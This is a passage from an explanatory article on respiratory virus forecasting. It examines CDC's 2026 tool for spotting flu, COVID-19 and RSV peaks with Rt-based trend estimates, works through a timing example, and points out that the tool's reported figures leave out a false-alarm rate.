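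A forecaster could also widen the ranges only when a turn seems likely, for example when a new variant is spreading or counts are unusually low for the season. This would keep the ranges narrower in quiet weeks. Johansson suggests accounting for the epidemic's phase in ensembles, though forecasters also have to estimate the phase in real time.

### CDC's tool for finding peaks

In early October 2026, CDC opened a website that estimates how respiratory viruses are spreading in states and local communities. It covers COVID-19, influenza and RSV, according to Halliburton (2026), in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*. Some coverage said it predicts influenza peaks up to three weeks ahead, which would be much better than the forecasts described so far.

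CDC claims only that the tool identifies peaks two to three weeks sooner than older methods at the state level, and up to a week and a half sooner at the community level, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). Because the comparison is with older methods, the tool could meet this claim without ever identifying a peak before it occurs.

The website uses CDC's epidemic trend estimates, which are based on the reproduction number Rt, the average number of people each infected person is infecting at a given time. CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season* explains that Rt shows whether infections are growing, stable or declining. Infections peak when Rt falls below 1, and hospital admissions peak some days later. An analyst with a good estimate of Rt may therefore recognise a peak in infections before admissions start to fall.

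Suppose influenza infections peak on 1 January and admissions on 8 January. An analyst who waits for three weeks of falling admissions will announce the peak on 29 January. One who uses Rt might announce it on 12 January, 17 days earlier but still four days after admissions peaked. With faster data, the announcement could come slightly before the peak in admissions. The most recent estimates of Rt are the least certain, because many of the newest infections have not yet led to a doctor's visit or a test.

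The figures in WSB-TV's report do not include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a method can identify peaks sooner by reacting to smaller dips. Holidays or late reports will cause some of those dips. The fairest test would record each announcement on the day CDC makes it during the 2026–27 season, then count how many of the announced peaks turn out to be real and measure how long before or after the actual peak each announcement came.
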